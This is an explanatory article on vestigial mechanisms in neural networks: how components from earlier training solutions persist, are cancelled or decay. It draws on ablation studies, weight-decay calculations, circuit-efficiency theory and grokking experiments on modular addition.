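# Vestiges of superseded mechanisms in later training checkpoints of neural networks

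## What counts as a vestige and how to recognise one

In neural networks, a vestige is a component that served an earlier solution to a task and remains detectable after the network's behaviour has moved to another solution. The term comes from biology, where the human tailbone is the standard example. Vestiges have many chances to form during training because a network often solves a problem one way for a while and then another way. No step in the procedure specifically removes the old components. Each update only shifts the weights in a direction that should lower the error, so the old components may stay useful, fall idle, keep running while something downstream cancels their effect, or shrink away. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because the most common test can give the same result for several of them.

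### The parts of the network

The weights of a neural network are its adjustable numbers. Training starts from random values and changes them over many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or a piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can run the network as it was at step 1,000 and at step 100,000 and compare its internal workings.

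The transformer is the design behind current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the design in terms of a running total: each layer reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. They call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum. After layer L the stream holds

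h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the vector for the input token itself. A final matrix converts the stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score that an exponential function then turns into a probability. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

The residual stream is a sum, so each component's direct contribution to each logit is also one term in a sum, ignoring a rescaling step called normalisation. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream by default, and a later layer can remove it only by adding its negative. The two terms then cancel in the total, even though both components are still running at full strength.

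Attention layers consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the stream's contents at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the current position. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the stream at each position separately, using a wide row of units called neurons. Verbs such as "read", "write" and "attend" are the field's shorthand for matrix arithmetic.

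A mechanism, or circuit, is the set of components that together carry out one computation. The simplest one in a language model needs no layers. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with zero layers, which can only use the current token to score the next, so its best policy is bigram prediction. As Sean Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, his 2026 essay on training, the bigram probability of "iguana" after "that" is the number of times "that iguana" occurs in a body of text, divided by the number of times "that" occurs. An n-gram model does the same with the last n−1 tokens. Every larger transformer also contains the direct path from the current token to scores for the next, so it has a route for bigram statistics from the first step of training.

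Trott also summarises an experiment by Tyler Chang and co-authors, who compared small transformers with n-gram models at successive checkpoints. The transformers were most similar to a unigram model (token frequency alone) at around step 1,000. Their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked, in that order. The same network therefore makes predictions in several ways during training, which raises the question of what happens to the mechanisms behind the early ones.

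Induction is a more capable solution, and it takes two heads in different layers. In the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so that the stream at C now carries the information "preceded by B". An induction head, in the later layer, matches the final B against these labels, attends to C, and raises C's logit. Elhage and colleagues found that the pair works even on repeated strings of random tokens, where stored statistics about language are no help. When the current token had not occurred before, their induction heads attended to the first token in the text and did next to nothing. (A head can thus be silent on most text and still be the network's main tool for one kind of input, which is worth remembering before anyone declares a head dead.)

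Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. If performance falls, the component was necessary for the behaviour. Researchers can also test whether a circuit is sufficient by disrupting everything outside it. Circuits seldom fully pass both tests. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance, so older mechanisms could go unnoticed in the remainder. They also stress that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only what the behaviour needs at that checkpoint, not how the head developed.

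### Saphra's argument for looking at history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, that trained networks may contain vestiges. She criticises the habit of inferring what a part of a network is for by examining only the finished network. She draws on biology, while granting that gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) is not literally evolution. A trait in a living animal may have lost its original function, or it may have mattered mainly as a precondition for a later trait, as light sensing did for the complex eye. It may also never have done anything, like junk DNA.

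Saphra's main reason for expecting vestiges like the tailbone in a network is that early and late behaviour differ so much. A language model that acts like an n-gram model at first and shows linguistic patterns later may well contain parts that suited the first regime and serve no purpose in the second. She also mentions the information bottleneck hypothesis, which holds that networks memorise their inputs before compressing them. If that is right, the memorised material could be necessary for reaching the final solution but useless afterwards.

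This is an argument that vestiges are possible, perhaps likely, but it does not identify one. Saphra recommends only that researchers take whatever analysis they planned for the final checkpoint and run it on several earlier ones too. She concedes that some claims, such as that a given neuron responds to a given property, need no evidence from earlier in training, and that causal claims need interventions as well as observation.

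Quanta Magazine's 2025 interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* uses selective neurons as an example of something that develops early and turns out not to matter in the end. These are units in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call them "a vestigial remnant of early training". The interview's description is a little too loose to define a vestige, because a by-product can also fit it.

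Biologists use the word spandrel for a trait that arose as a side effect and never had a use. Saphra discusses the term in a second essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, and gives the human chin as a proposed example. A spandrel and a vestige can look identical in a finished network, where both may be conspicuous, tidy and useless. Ablating a vestige would have hurt the network at some early checkpoint, whereas ablating a spandrel would not have hurt it at any checkpoint. Without the early checkpoints, there seems to be no way to tell them apart.

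The same essay describes the hardest case for the ablation method. Saphra supposes that attention heads tracking grammatical relations arise early in training, and that the model then gradually develops a richer representation that does not rely on them. By then, the rest of the network has adapted to the heads. Their output no longer helps with the task, and other components have acquired weights that cancel it. If a researcher removes the heads, those components still subtract the missing output, which introduces an error. Performance drops, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model uses the heads to perform the task.

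Saphra's example is hypothetical and doesn't show that real heads behave this way. But it does mean that "removing it does damage" and "the network uses it" are different claims. She also warns in The Gradient that an ablation puts the network into a state that didn't occur in training, and networks can behave erratically in unfamiliar states whatever the removed part was doing.

The method can also fail in the other direction. Ablating a structure at the end of training can be harmless even if the structure was essential earlier, just as webbing for gliding may have to evolve before wings can.

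### Four conditions a vestige can be in

Measurements should differ depending on whether a vestige is reused, dormant, cancelled or decaying. It is reused if the later solution depends on it, whether for its old job or a new one. It is dormant if its weights are intact but it has almost no effect on the network's outputs, and cancelled if it still produces its old output but later components counteract it. It is decaying if its weights or contribution are shrinking towards zero, for instance under weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step.

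| Condition | Size of weights | Size of output | Ablating the component alone | Ablating it with whatever counteracts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused | Normal | Normal | Damage, on the old job or a new one | Still damage (often there is nothing that counteracts it) |
| Dormant | Normal and steady | Near zero, or normal but without effect downstream | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Cancelled | Normal | Large | Damage if the counterweight is fixed; almost no change if the counterweight depends on the component's output | Almost no change |
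| Decaying | Usually falling from one checkpoint to the next | Falling | Small, and smaller at each checkpoint | Also small and falling |

In the table, "size of weights" is ambiguous for an attention head, because two matrices applied in sequence determine what the head writes, and only their product matters. One matrix can halve while the other doubles without changing what the head does, so the size to measure is that of their product.

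Identifying decay also requires at least two checkpoints, because a small weight at a single checkpoint might be shrinking, growing or not changing. Dormancy is relative to a set of inputs, as shown by the induction heads that did nothing when the input contained no repeat. A test for dormancy therefore has to include inputs on which the component would have performed its old function.

The conditions can overlap. A cancelled head and the component that cancels it might shrink together over time, and a head might be reused on computer code but dormant on prose.

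### Two heads that cancel

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a language model learned early in training that "Francisco" usually comes after "San", and that a head from that stage adds 2 to the logit of "Francisco" whenever the current token is "San". Later the model learned to use the surrounding text, and a second head, in a later layer, now subtracts 2 from the same logit on the same token.

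This hypothetical example considers only the tokens "Marino" and "Francisco". In a text about San Marino, where "Francisco" is wrong, the rest of the network gives "Marino" a logit of 3.0 and "Francisco" a logit of 1.5. In a text about California, the two logits are swapped. The average loss in the last column assumes that the two texts are equally common.

| Removed | San Marino text: logit of "Francisco" | Probability of the right answer | California text: logit of "Francisco" | Probability of the right answer | Average loss |
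|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 82% | 3.0 | 82% | 0.20 |
| Old head | −0.5 | 97% | 1.0 | 38% | 0.50 |
| Later head | 3.5 | 38% | 5.0 | 97% | 0.50 |
| Both heads | 1.5 | 82% | 3.0 | 82% | 0.20 |

A researcher who tests only on the San Marino text would find that removing the old head improves the model, and would probably conclude that the old head is harmful and the later head vital. Testing only on the California text would suggest the opposite. Averaged over both texts, each head looks necessary, since removing either one multiplies the loss by about two and a half. (The average rises because the loss is logarithmic, so a confident mistake adds more to it than a confident success subtracts.) This is a small example of Saphra's hard case. Only the last row shows that the two heads together contribute nothing.

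The pattern can be summarised as the rise in loss from removing both heads minus the rises from removing each alone: 0 − 0.30 − 0.30 = −0.60. A clearly negative value suggests cancellation. A positive value suggests redundancy, where either component can compensate for the loss of the other, so removing one looks harmless but removing both does not. If the two effects are additive, the value is near zero.

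All of this assumed a fixed counterweight, one that subtracts 2 whatever the old head does. The later head could instead read the old head's output from the residual stream and write its negative. Removing the old head then leaves nothing to cancel, so "Francisco" stays at 1.5 in the San Marino text, just as it would if the old head were dormant. Removing only the later head distinguishes the two cases, because the old head's +2 is no longer cancelled.

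Reactive counterweights of this kind exist in at least one small language model. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) followed the output of one first-layer head through the residual stream of a fully trained four-layer transformer. It measured the projection ratio, a·b / |b|², which gives the share of the head's output (b) that is present in the stream (a). The ratio stayed at about 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased roughly 90 per cent of the output. Preventing those six heads from reading the first head's output removed most of the erasure, raising the ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91.

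This is good evidence that the first-layer head's output is cancelled, but not that the head is a vestige, because the study used a single finished model and didn't examine what the head did earlier in training. The cancellation could also be functional. The residual stream has limited room, so a head might write something that the next layer uses and a later layer then erases. (Elhage and colleagues had speculated about such "memory management" two years earlier.) Ablating both the head and the components that cancel its output should distinguish the two explanations. If the pair is a leftover, removing both does no damage, but if a layer in between uses the head's output, performance still suffers.

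The same experiment exposes a weakness in direct logit attribution, a popular way to measure a component's output. The method converts that output directly into logits and ignores everything downstream. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61 per cent of what the method credited to the first-layer head, so a component can have a large attributed output but a small real effect.

On four test prompts, the credited amount hardly changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text. When an output is nearly constant like this, the choice of ablation matters a lot. Setting the output to zero removes the constant, but replacing it with its average puts almost the same constant back, so the test will show little or no effect even where a fixed counterweight exists. In the San Francisco example, averaging over cases where the current token is "San" would replace +2 with +2.

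The components that cancel a vestige's output are also hard to find. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is few enough to test, but testing pairs would miss most of the cancellation when it is spread over many components. Janiak and colleagues needed six heads to account for most of the erasure of one head's output, and Saphra's scenario spreads the cancellation over whole subnetworks. Screening for components that write in the opposite direction to the vestige, then ablating them as a group, seems more promising.

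### What a claim of vestigiality needs

Calling a component a vestige is partly a claim about the past, so work on the final checkpoint alone cannot support it. Biderman and colleagues, whose position paper Trott quotes at length, make this point about the whole field. They describe models as snapshots of a process, and they want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as how the finished model produces it. Research on vestiges has to ask about development, because a vestige is by definition left over from an earlier mechanism.

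The first step is to show that the component once did the old job. An attention pattern in an early checkpoint can suggest this, but it is better evidence if ablating the component at that checkpoint damages the old behaviour more than ablating comparable components does. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) has an example from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. The task was to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, removing one attention head hurt performance earlier in training, and removing another head in the same layer hurt it later.

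Removing both heads gave a more consistent drop throughout training. This suggests that the two overlap, which is a reason for caution about calling the first head obsolete. The task had not changed either, which matters for the next requirement. The network's behaviour must have moved to a different solution. Average loss is a poor guide to this because many different changes can lower it. Inputs on which the old and new solutions give different answers are more useful. In the San Marino text, for example, a bigram rule favours "Francisco" and the context favours "Marino".

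The requirement also rules out a common lookalike, a neuron that has been replaced in a circuit whose mechanism persists. Biderman and colleagues cite work on circuits across checkpoints in which the overall mechanism stayed much the same while the neurons taking part in it fluctuated considerably.

The last piece of evidence is what the component does now. The table's columns list what to check: its weights and output at several late checkpoints, the effect of ablating it alone, and the effect of ablating it together with any component that writes against it. Showing that a component is "cancelled" takes the most work, because it requires finding the opposing component and then ablating both.

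Recognising a vestige this way requires checkpoints from earlier in training, which are often unavailable. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. A second run matters because small accidents early in training can permanently change how a network develops, so a vestige found in one run might be specific to that run.

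## What theory predicts for a mechanism that is no longer needed

Weight decay is the one standard part of training that pushes a weight towards zero whether or not the weight does anything, so it is the obvious candidate for removing vestiges. Its effect on a weight that nothing else acts on is easy to calculate and depends heavily on the training settings. Weight decay would erase an abandoned mechanism in a well-known toy network but leave most of one in place in a language model with weak decay. It is harder to predict when the training data will stop supporting the old mechanism, and decay acts unopposed only after that point.

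### Free decay

AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, changes a weight w at each step to

w_new = (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight-decay coefficient and u is the push from the training data. AdamW computes u from a running average of the gradient (how the loss changes as the weight changes), divided by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. The shrinking term doesn't go through that division, which is why researchers call this kind of decay "decoupled".

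If the weight no longer affects the loss, its gradient is zero, u soon dies out and only the shrinking is left. After N steps the weight keeps

(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − η_Nλ) ≈ exp(−λ·Ση)

of its size, where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over those steps. With a constant learning rate, half the weight is gone after about 0.69/(ηλ) steps.

A mechanism usually runs through more than one matrix. An attention head's output depends on the product of two matrices, so if each shrinks to a fraction r of its original size, the output shrinks to r² of its original size. In general, the output of a path through k matrices shrinks to rᵏ, where k includes only the matrices that the vestige alone uses. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, is not included because the whole network uses it, and the gradients from its other uses maintain it.

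Attention patterns can fade faster than the weights that produce them. The score a head gives each earlier token depends on the product of two separate weight matrices, and an exponential function turns the scores into shares of attention. If a head scores one token 5 points above each of 99 others, that token gets 60 per cent of the attention. If both matrices then shrink to 62 per cent of their size, the lead drops to 1.9 points and the token's share to about 6 per cent.

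### Modular addition and a language model

The clearest case comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They used AdamW with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1, and each step used the whole training set, so an epoch is one step. Their main network memorised its training examples, then built a general algorithm, then shed the memorised solution in a cleanup phase from about epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000.

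Over those 4,600 steps Ση is 4.6, so a weight without support from the data would shrink to exp(−4.6), or about 1 per cent, of its size. The weight's half-life is 693 steps. A path through two matrices would shrink to about 0.01 per cent over the same 4,600 steps. Training went on to epoch 40,000, and another 26,000 steps of free decay would reduce whatever was left of the weight by a factor of about 200 billion.

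The data evidently supported the memorising weights for much of the time before cleanup. The general algorithm began to form around epoch 1,400. If the memorising weights had decayed freely from then on, they would have shrunk to 0.03 per cent of their size over the 8,000 steps before cleanup, leaving almost nothing to clean up. But test loss stayed high until cleanup. So free decay doesn't start when a better mechanism appears, and may start much later.

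Suppose that Pythia 160M, a language model, trained with λ = 0.01 and that its learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 0.0006 to 0.00006 over 143,000 steps. The average learning rate would be the midpoint, 0.00033, so Ση would be about 47. That is ten times the sum for the cleanup phase, but λ is a hundred times smaller. A weight that lost its support at the start of training would keep 62 per cent of its size by the end, and a two-matrix path would keep 39 per cent.

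The table adds a mechanism abandoned halfway through the same schedule, and repeats both calculations with λ = 0.1.

| Setting | Steps of free decay | λ·Ση | One weight keeps | Two-matrix path keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, λ = 1 | 4,600 | 4.6 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Language model, λ = 0.01, whole run | 143,000 | 0.47 | 62% | 39% |
| Language model, λ = 0.01, second half | 71,500 | 0.11 | 89% | 80% |
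| Language model, λ = 0.1, whole run | 143,000 | 4.7 | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| Language model, λ = 0.1, second half | 71,500 | 1.1 | 32% | 10% |

How much of a vestige survives depends on the weight decay coefficient λ. At λ = 0.1, the language model erases an early vestige about as thoroughly as the toy network does, so language models do not all preserve vestiges. Survival also depends on when the mechanism is abandoned, because about three quarters of a cosine schedule's summed learning rate, Ση, falls in the first half of training. Even with this stronger decay, a mechanism abandoned at the midpoint keeps about a third of each weight.

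Weight decay alone may erase vestiges in toy models but leave them in some language models. A toy network that ends up without vestiges is therefore weak evidence about a language model unless the two have a similar λ·Ση (the weight decay coefficient times the summed learning rate), counted from the point where the mechanism was no longer needed.

### What interferes with free decay

The formula assumes that only decay changes the weight and that a smaller weight has a smaller effect. Either assumption can fail in a real network.

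Most language models normalise (rescale) the residual stream before each layer reads it. If every component's output shrank by half, the rescaling would undo the change, so a vestige's influence depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream. A vestige can therefore fade without any decay, because newer components write larger outputs. It can also keep its full influence while shrinking, if the rest of the stream shrinks in proportion. Nanda and colleagues' network had no normalisation layers, which is one reason the calculation suits it.

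A superseded mechanism may also still help on a few inputs, and then a residual gradient opposes the decay. Take plain gradient descent on a single weight, and suppose that the loss is a parabola with curvature h and its minimum at w₀. Adding a decay term moves the resting point from w₀ to

w = w₀ · h / (h + λ)

The weight keeps 90 per cent of its size for as long as training lasts if h is nine times λ, and half if h equals λ.

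Residual gradients matter even more under AdamW, because it divides each gradient by that gradient's own typical size. A faint gradient that always points the same way therefore gives a push u of about 1, the same as a strong one, unless it falls below a floor set in the algorithm. For a weight of 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the opposing decay term is only 0.0005, so almost any consistent use of the old mechanism would maintain it. A consistent gradient against the mechanism is just as powerful. At a learning rate of 0.0003, it would take the weight to zero in under 200 steps, whereas decay alone would need over 200,000 steps to halve it. The 62 per cent figure is thus a prediction about weights that don't affect the loss, and few mechanisms are likely to meet that condition exactly.

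Training normally uses a random batch of data at each step, so the gradient of a useless weight fluctuates around zero, and AdamW's division scales the fluctuations up. The weight takes random steps of roughly η, and weight decay eventually limits the resulting spread to about √(η/2λ). The old value still shrinks as the formula predicts, but random changes accumulate on top of it. Weaker decay preserves more of the old value but also lets in more noise, so the overall size of a matrix is a poor guide to how much of the vestige remains. The late matrix's overlap with the same matrix at an early checkpoint is a better measure.

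Finally, idle weights are spare capacity, so training may build something new in them. The old pattern can then disappear far faster than weight decay would remove it. If the new function would have formed equally well from random weights, it has overwritten the old structure rather than reused it.

### Circuit efficiency

In modular addition, the memorised solution gets every training example right, so it isn't obvious why training would stop maintaining it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this by comparing the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that each solution needs. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits from the same norm.

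Once a circuit gets all the training examples right, multiplying its logits by any number above 1 lowers the prediction loss, because the right answers become more confident. The prediction loss therefore pushes every correct circuit to grow, while weight decay pushes it to shrink. Suppose a memorising circuit and a general circuit produce identical logits on the training set. The prediction loss then depends only on their combined strength, so training can move strength between them without changing any training prediction. If the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, moving strength to it reduces the total norm, and the total loss keeps falling long after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent.

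How outputs scale with weights determines whether the memorising circuit loses all its strength or only some of it. In a network of κ layers with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero) and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore model the norm of a circuit of strength s as s^(1/κ)·P, where P is its norm at strength 1.

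For example, suppose P is 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one, and the data require a combined strength of 10. Weight decay penalises the squared norm.

- With κ = 1, the penalty is the square of the general strength plus four times the square of the memorising strength. Putting all 10 into the general circuit costs 100. Splitting it 8 and 2 costs 64 + 16 = 80, which is the minimum.
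- With κ = 2, the penalty is the general strength plus four times the memorising strength. All 10 in the general circuit costs 10, and the 8–2 split costs 16, so the best solution leaves the memorising circuit with nothing.

Varma and colleagues prove more generally that only the most efficient circuit keeps any strength at the optimum when κ is 2 or more, and that every circuit keeps some, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), when κ is below 2. Their simulation of grokking used κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2, for which the formula gives the memorising circuit an eighth of the general circuit's strength. Weight decay would never remove this vestige, which still raises the logits of wrong answers on unseen inputs, but not by enough to change the prediction.

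This agrees with the free-decay calculation. Mechanisms that run through several matrices should vanish faster and more completely than those that depend on only one. The value of κ for a real transformer is unclear, though, because circuits share matrices and normalisation interferes with the scaling.

Varma and colleagues' experiments somewhat favour coexistence. They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with amounts of data at which the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least six of the 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, as a lasting mixture of the circuits would produce. In a separate set of runs, the ratio between the two circuits' logits changed smoothly with the amount of data, over six orders of magnitude. An abrupt switch would be more likely if one circuit always displaced the other completely.

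#### Why the general circuit is cheaper

A memorising circuit needs extra weight for nearly every additional example, whereas a general circuit already handles new examples. With enough training data, memorising should therefore need more weight than generalising. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks to contain only one kind of circuit, using random labels to force memorisation and large training sets to produce the general algorithm. The weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the amount of data in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the general ones. Results varied widely with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some general ones.

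Under this theory, the older mechanism can therefore sometimes replace the newer one. When the training set is small enough, memorising is more efficient than generalising, and a network that has already generalised can go back to memorising.

Some networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculate that gradient descent has some other built-in tendency with a similar effect. They also have no direct way to isolate the memorising circuit, so they count everything in the logits that doesn't fit the general algorithm as memorisation, a method they say underestimates memorisation. In one run, measured memorisation on the correct answers was near zero around epoch 4,000 while test loss was still falling, and they infer that memorised wrong answers were still fading on the test inputs. A measurement of zero therefore doesn't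 show that no memorisation was left.

The argument is harder to apply to language models. Varma and colleagues note that efficiency isn't well defined there, because no circuit gets all the training data right. The early solution may also be the more efficient one, unlike in modular addition. In a language model it is something like bigram prediction, which is simple and probably efficient. Where the current token alone is enough to predict the next, a richer mechanism has no obvious efficiency advantage, and weight decay could favour keeping the old one.

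### Norm minimisation on the zero-loss set

Varma and colleagues treat circuits as units with adjustable strengths. A later paper, *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025), instead describes how the weights themselves move. In a network with enough weights, many settings fit the training data perfectly, and together they form the zero-loss set. Musat proves that once a network has memorised its data, training with very weak weight decay approximately follows this set in whichever direction reduces the weights' norm fastest.

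Near the set of weights where the prediction loss is zero, the gradient of that loss is almost perpendicular to the set. The prediction loss therefore only keeps the network close to the set, and weight decay alone moves the network along it.

Musat's smallest example is a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. This is a kind of memorisation, because the model gets 1 + 1 right but gives 6 for 1 + 3. Over the next few hundred steps, the weights slide along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), which has the smallest norm on the line and adds any two numbers correctly.

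Free decay applies here in a more general form, to a combination of weights that does not affect the prediction loss. The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so their difference gets no gradient and shrinks exponentially from 2 towards 0. Both weights are still used, and one of them even grows.

A cancelled vestige is a combination of this kind. In the earlier San Francisco example, one head adds 2 to a logit and a later head subtracts 2. Shrinking only one would raise the loss, but shrinking both together reduces the norm without changing any prediction. If the two paths run through the same number of matrices, free decay also shrinks them at the same rate, so they stay balanced as they fade. A cancelled pair should be temporary in this regime, although it can outlast the training run if λ·Ση is small.

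The three-weight version of the example suggests that norm minimisation can erase all trace of earlier training. Musat started it from four different points, and every run ended at about (1, 1, 1). In a nonlinear network, the zero-loss set is curved and the norm can have several local minima on it, so the mechanism the network used first could still affect which minimum it reaches.

Musat's proof covers squared-error loss, infinitesimally small steps, and a penalty on the squared norm in the limit where λ goes to zero. It doesn't cover AdamW, which changes the direction of movement by scaling each parameter's gradient separately. In small two-layer networks trained on modular addition, Musat compared the updates with the predicted direction and found that they matched best during grokking. He also cites concurrent work by Boursier and co-authors (2026), who prove a very similar result, in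 which a fast phase of fitting the data is followed by a slow drift towards smaller norm.

Ordinary language-model pretraining never gets near zero loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. There may still be directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and weight decay would act along them in much the same way. But a run with λ·Ση of 0.47 would end before decay had halved the weights along such a direction. The vestiges in a finished model therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on where it would eventually have settled.

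### Three proposed fates

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a more ambitious account, with explicit predictions about which circuits last. Xu takes a window of about 10 to 30 recent weight updates and finds the main directions of movement, ordered by strength. Usually one to three directions dominate. The important quantity is the gap in strength between the weakest dominant direction and the strongest of the rest. The directions are stable when the gap is wide and mix when it closes. Xu identifies these closings with abrupt changes in what the network can do.

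In this account a circuit can meet one of three fates:

- It survives to the final model if its gap stays wide, the data keep driving it, and the curvature of the loss along its direction is greater than λ.
- A transition destroys it if another direction catches up in strength and closes the gap. The weakest dominant circuit is the most exposed, since the stronger ones have wider gaps.
- Weight decay compresses it if the curvature is less than λ, until it is indistinguishable from the background. Xu says that this is how memorising circuits die.

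The curvature condition comes from the parabola example, where a weight rests at h/(h + λ) of its preferred value. The boundary is gradual, because under this formula a circuit with curvature just below λ would keep almost half its size. A circuit compressed by decay can therefore leave a detectable vestige.

The fates Xu describes only partly match the four conditions a vestige can be in. In Xu's scheme, a mechanism survives only if the data continues to support it. This fits a reused mechanism, but not a dormant one that lasts only because training ends before decay can remove it. A cancelled mechanism doesn't clearly fit any of the fates.

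The three fates are essentially untested. Xu calls the survival criterion a heuristic and leaves its derivation to companion notes. Xu also reports eight tests of the wider framework, on models with up to 124 million parameters, and counts seven as successes and one as inconclusive. None of these tests follows a circuit from its formation to one of the three fates.

The closest test compares training with and without weight decay on modular arithmetic and two small sequence tasks. All 24 runs with weight decay grokked, but only 1 of the 24 without it did, and the gap between the second and third strongest directions narrowed sharply in the runs that grokked. This fits Xu's account, but Varma and colleagues' explanation also predicts that weight decay should promote grokking, so the result doesn't favour either. The one run that grokked without weight decay is a problem for Xu's account, because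 its condition for grokking implies that this never happens.

Xu's theory also can't yet predict what will happen to a particular attention head, because a "circuit" in Xu's equations is a direction of change that can involve every layer at once. Xu argues that one such change may appear to other researchers as many separate circuits. A direct test would measure the curvature of the loss along the weights of old mechanisms at a checkpoint where the network is coming to rely on them less, then check at later checkpoints whether the mechanisms with curvature below λ are the ones that shrink.

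## What remains of memorisation after grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. On modular addition, researchers know exactly which algorithm replaces memorisation, so they can subtract that algorithm from a finished network's output and examine the remainder. In experiments of this kind published in 2023, memorisation started to weaken thousands of training steps before test accuracy rose. A small remainder was still present at the end of training, but it does nothing useful, and much of it is probably a by-product of the new algorithm rather than a vestige of memorisation.

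### Subtracting the general algorithm

Nanda and colleagues gave their networks two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 112. The main network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and the rest served as the test set.

The general algorithm treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, which the researchers call a frequency. The network then works in three steps:

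1. The embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using the standard identities for the sum of two angles.
3. The output matrices give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

One frequency is not enough to single out the right answer, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. With k = 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The main network used five "key frequencies", with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

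The logits for any one answer form a 113-by-113 grid, with one entry for each input pair. A Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of 12,769 waves. Nanda and colleagues used the waves to define two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and the 20 that belong to the key frequencies. It shows how well the general algorithm would do alone.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do without the general algorithm, and so tracks memorisation.

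Excluded loss depends on the assumption that memorised answers are spread across all the waves, because they follow no periodic pattern. Deleting 20 of the 12,769 waves should then remove under 0.2 per cent of what was memorised. This is plausible, but Varma and colleagues say they don't understand the algorithm behind memorisation, which makes the assumption hard to check.

### Memorisation weakens before test accuracy rises

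During the memorisation phase, up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. The network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies.

Training and test loss then barely change from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, a phase that Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation. Excluded loss rises during this phase, so the part of the network outside the general algorithm fits the training pairs less and less well. Restricted loss and the sum of the squared weights both begin to fall.

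During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, test loss drops suddenly and the sum of the squared weights falls sharply. Restricted loss keeps falling, while excluded loss levels off.

By the time test accuracy rises, the network has been relying less and less on memorisation for thousands of epochs. This gradual change can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Both circuits raise the logit of the right answer on a training pair, but on an unseen pair the general circuit raises the right answer and the memorising circuit raises a wrong one, so the network's answer becomes correct only once the general circuit has the larger effect.

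| Stage | Memorising circuit adds | General circuit adds | Right answer's logit on a training pair | Result on an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0 | 10 | Wrong, 10 to 0 |
| Late circuit formation | 7 | 6 | 13 | Wrong, 7 to 6 |
| Start of cleanup | 6 | 7 | 13 | Right, 7 to 6 |
| After cleanup | 1 | 12 | 13 | Right, 12 to 1 |

By the second row, memorisation has lost 30 per cent of its strength, but test accuracy has not improved. In the last row, memorisation still has a tenth of its original strength, though one could not tell this from test accuracy either.

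Two observations from real networks are consistent with this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the network was more accurate during training than when it was intact, so a usable general algorithm was already present while the output was still memorised. In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, and the general circuit contributed more to the right answer than the memorising circuit by step 1,500, but test loss only started to fall around step 3,500.

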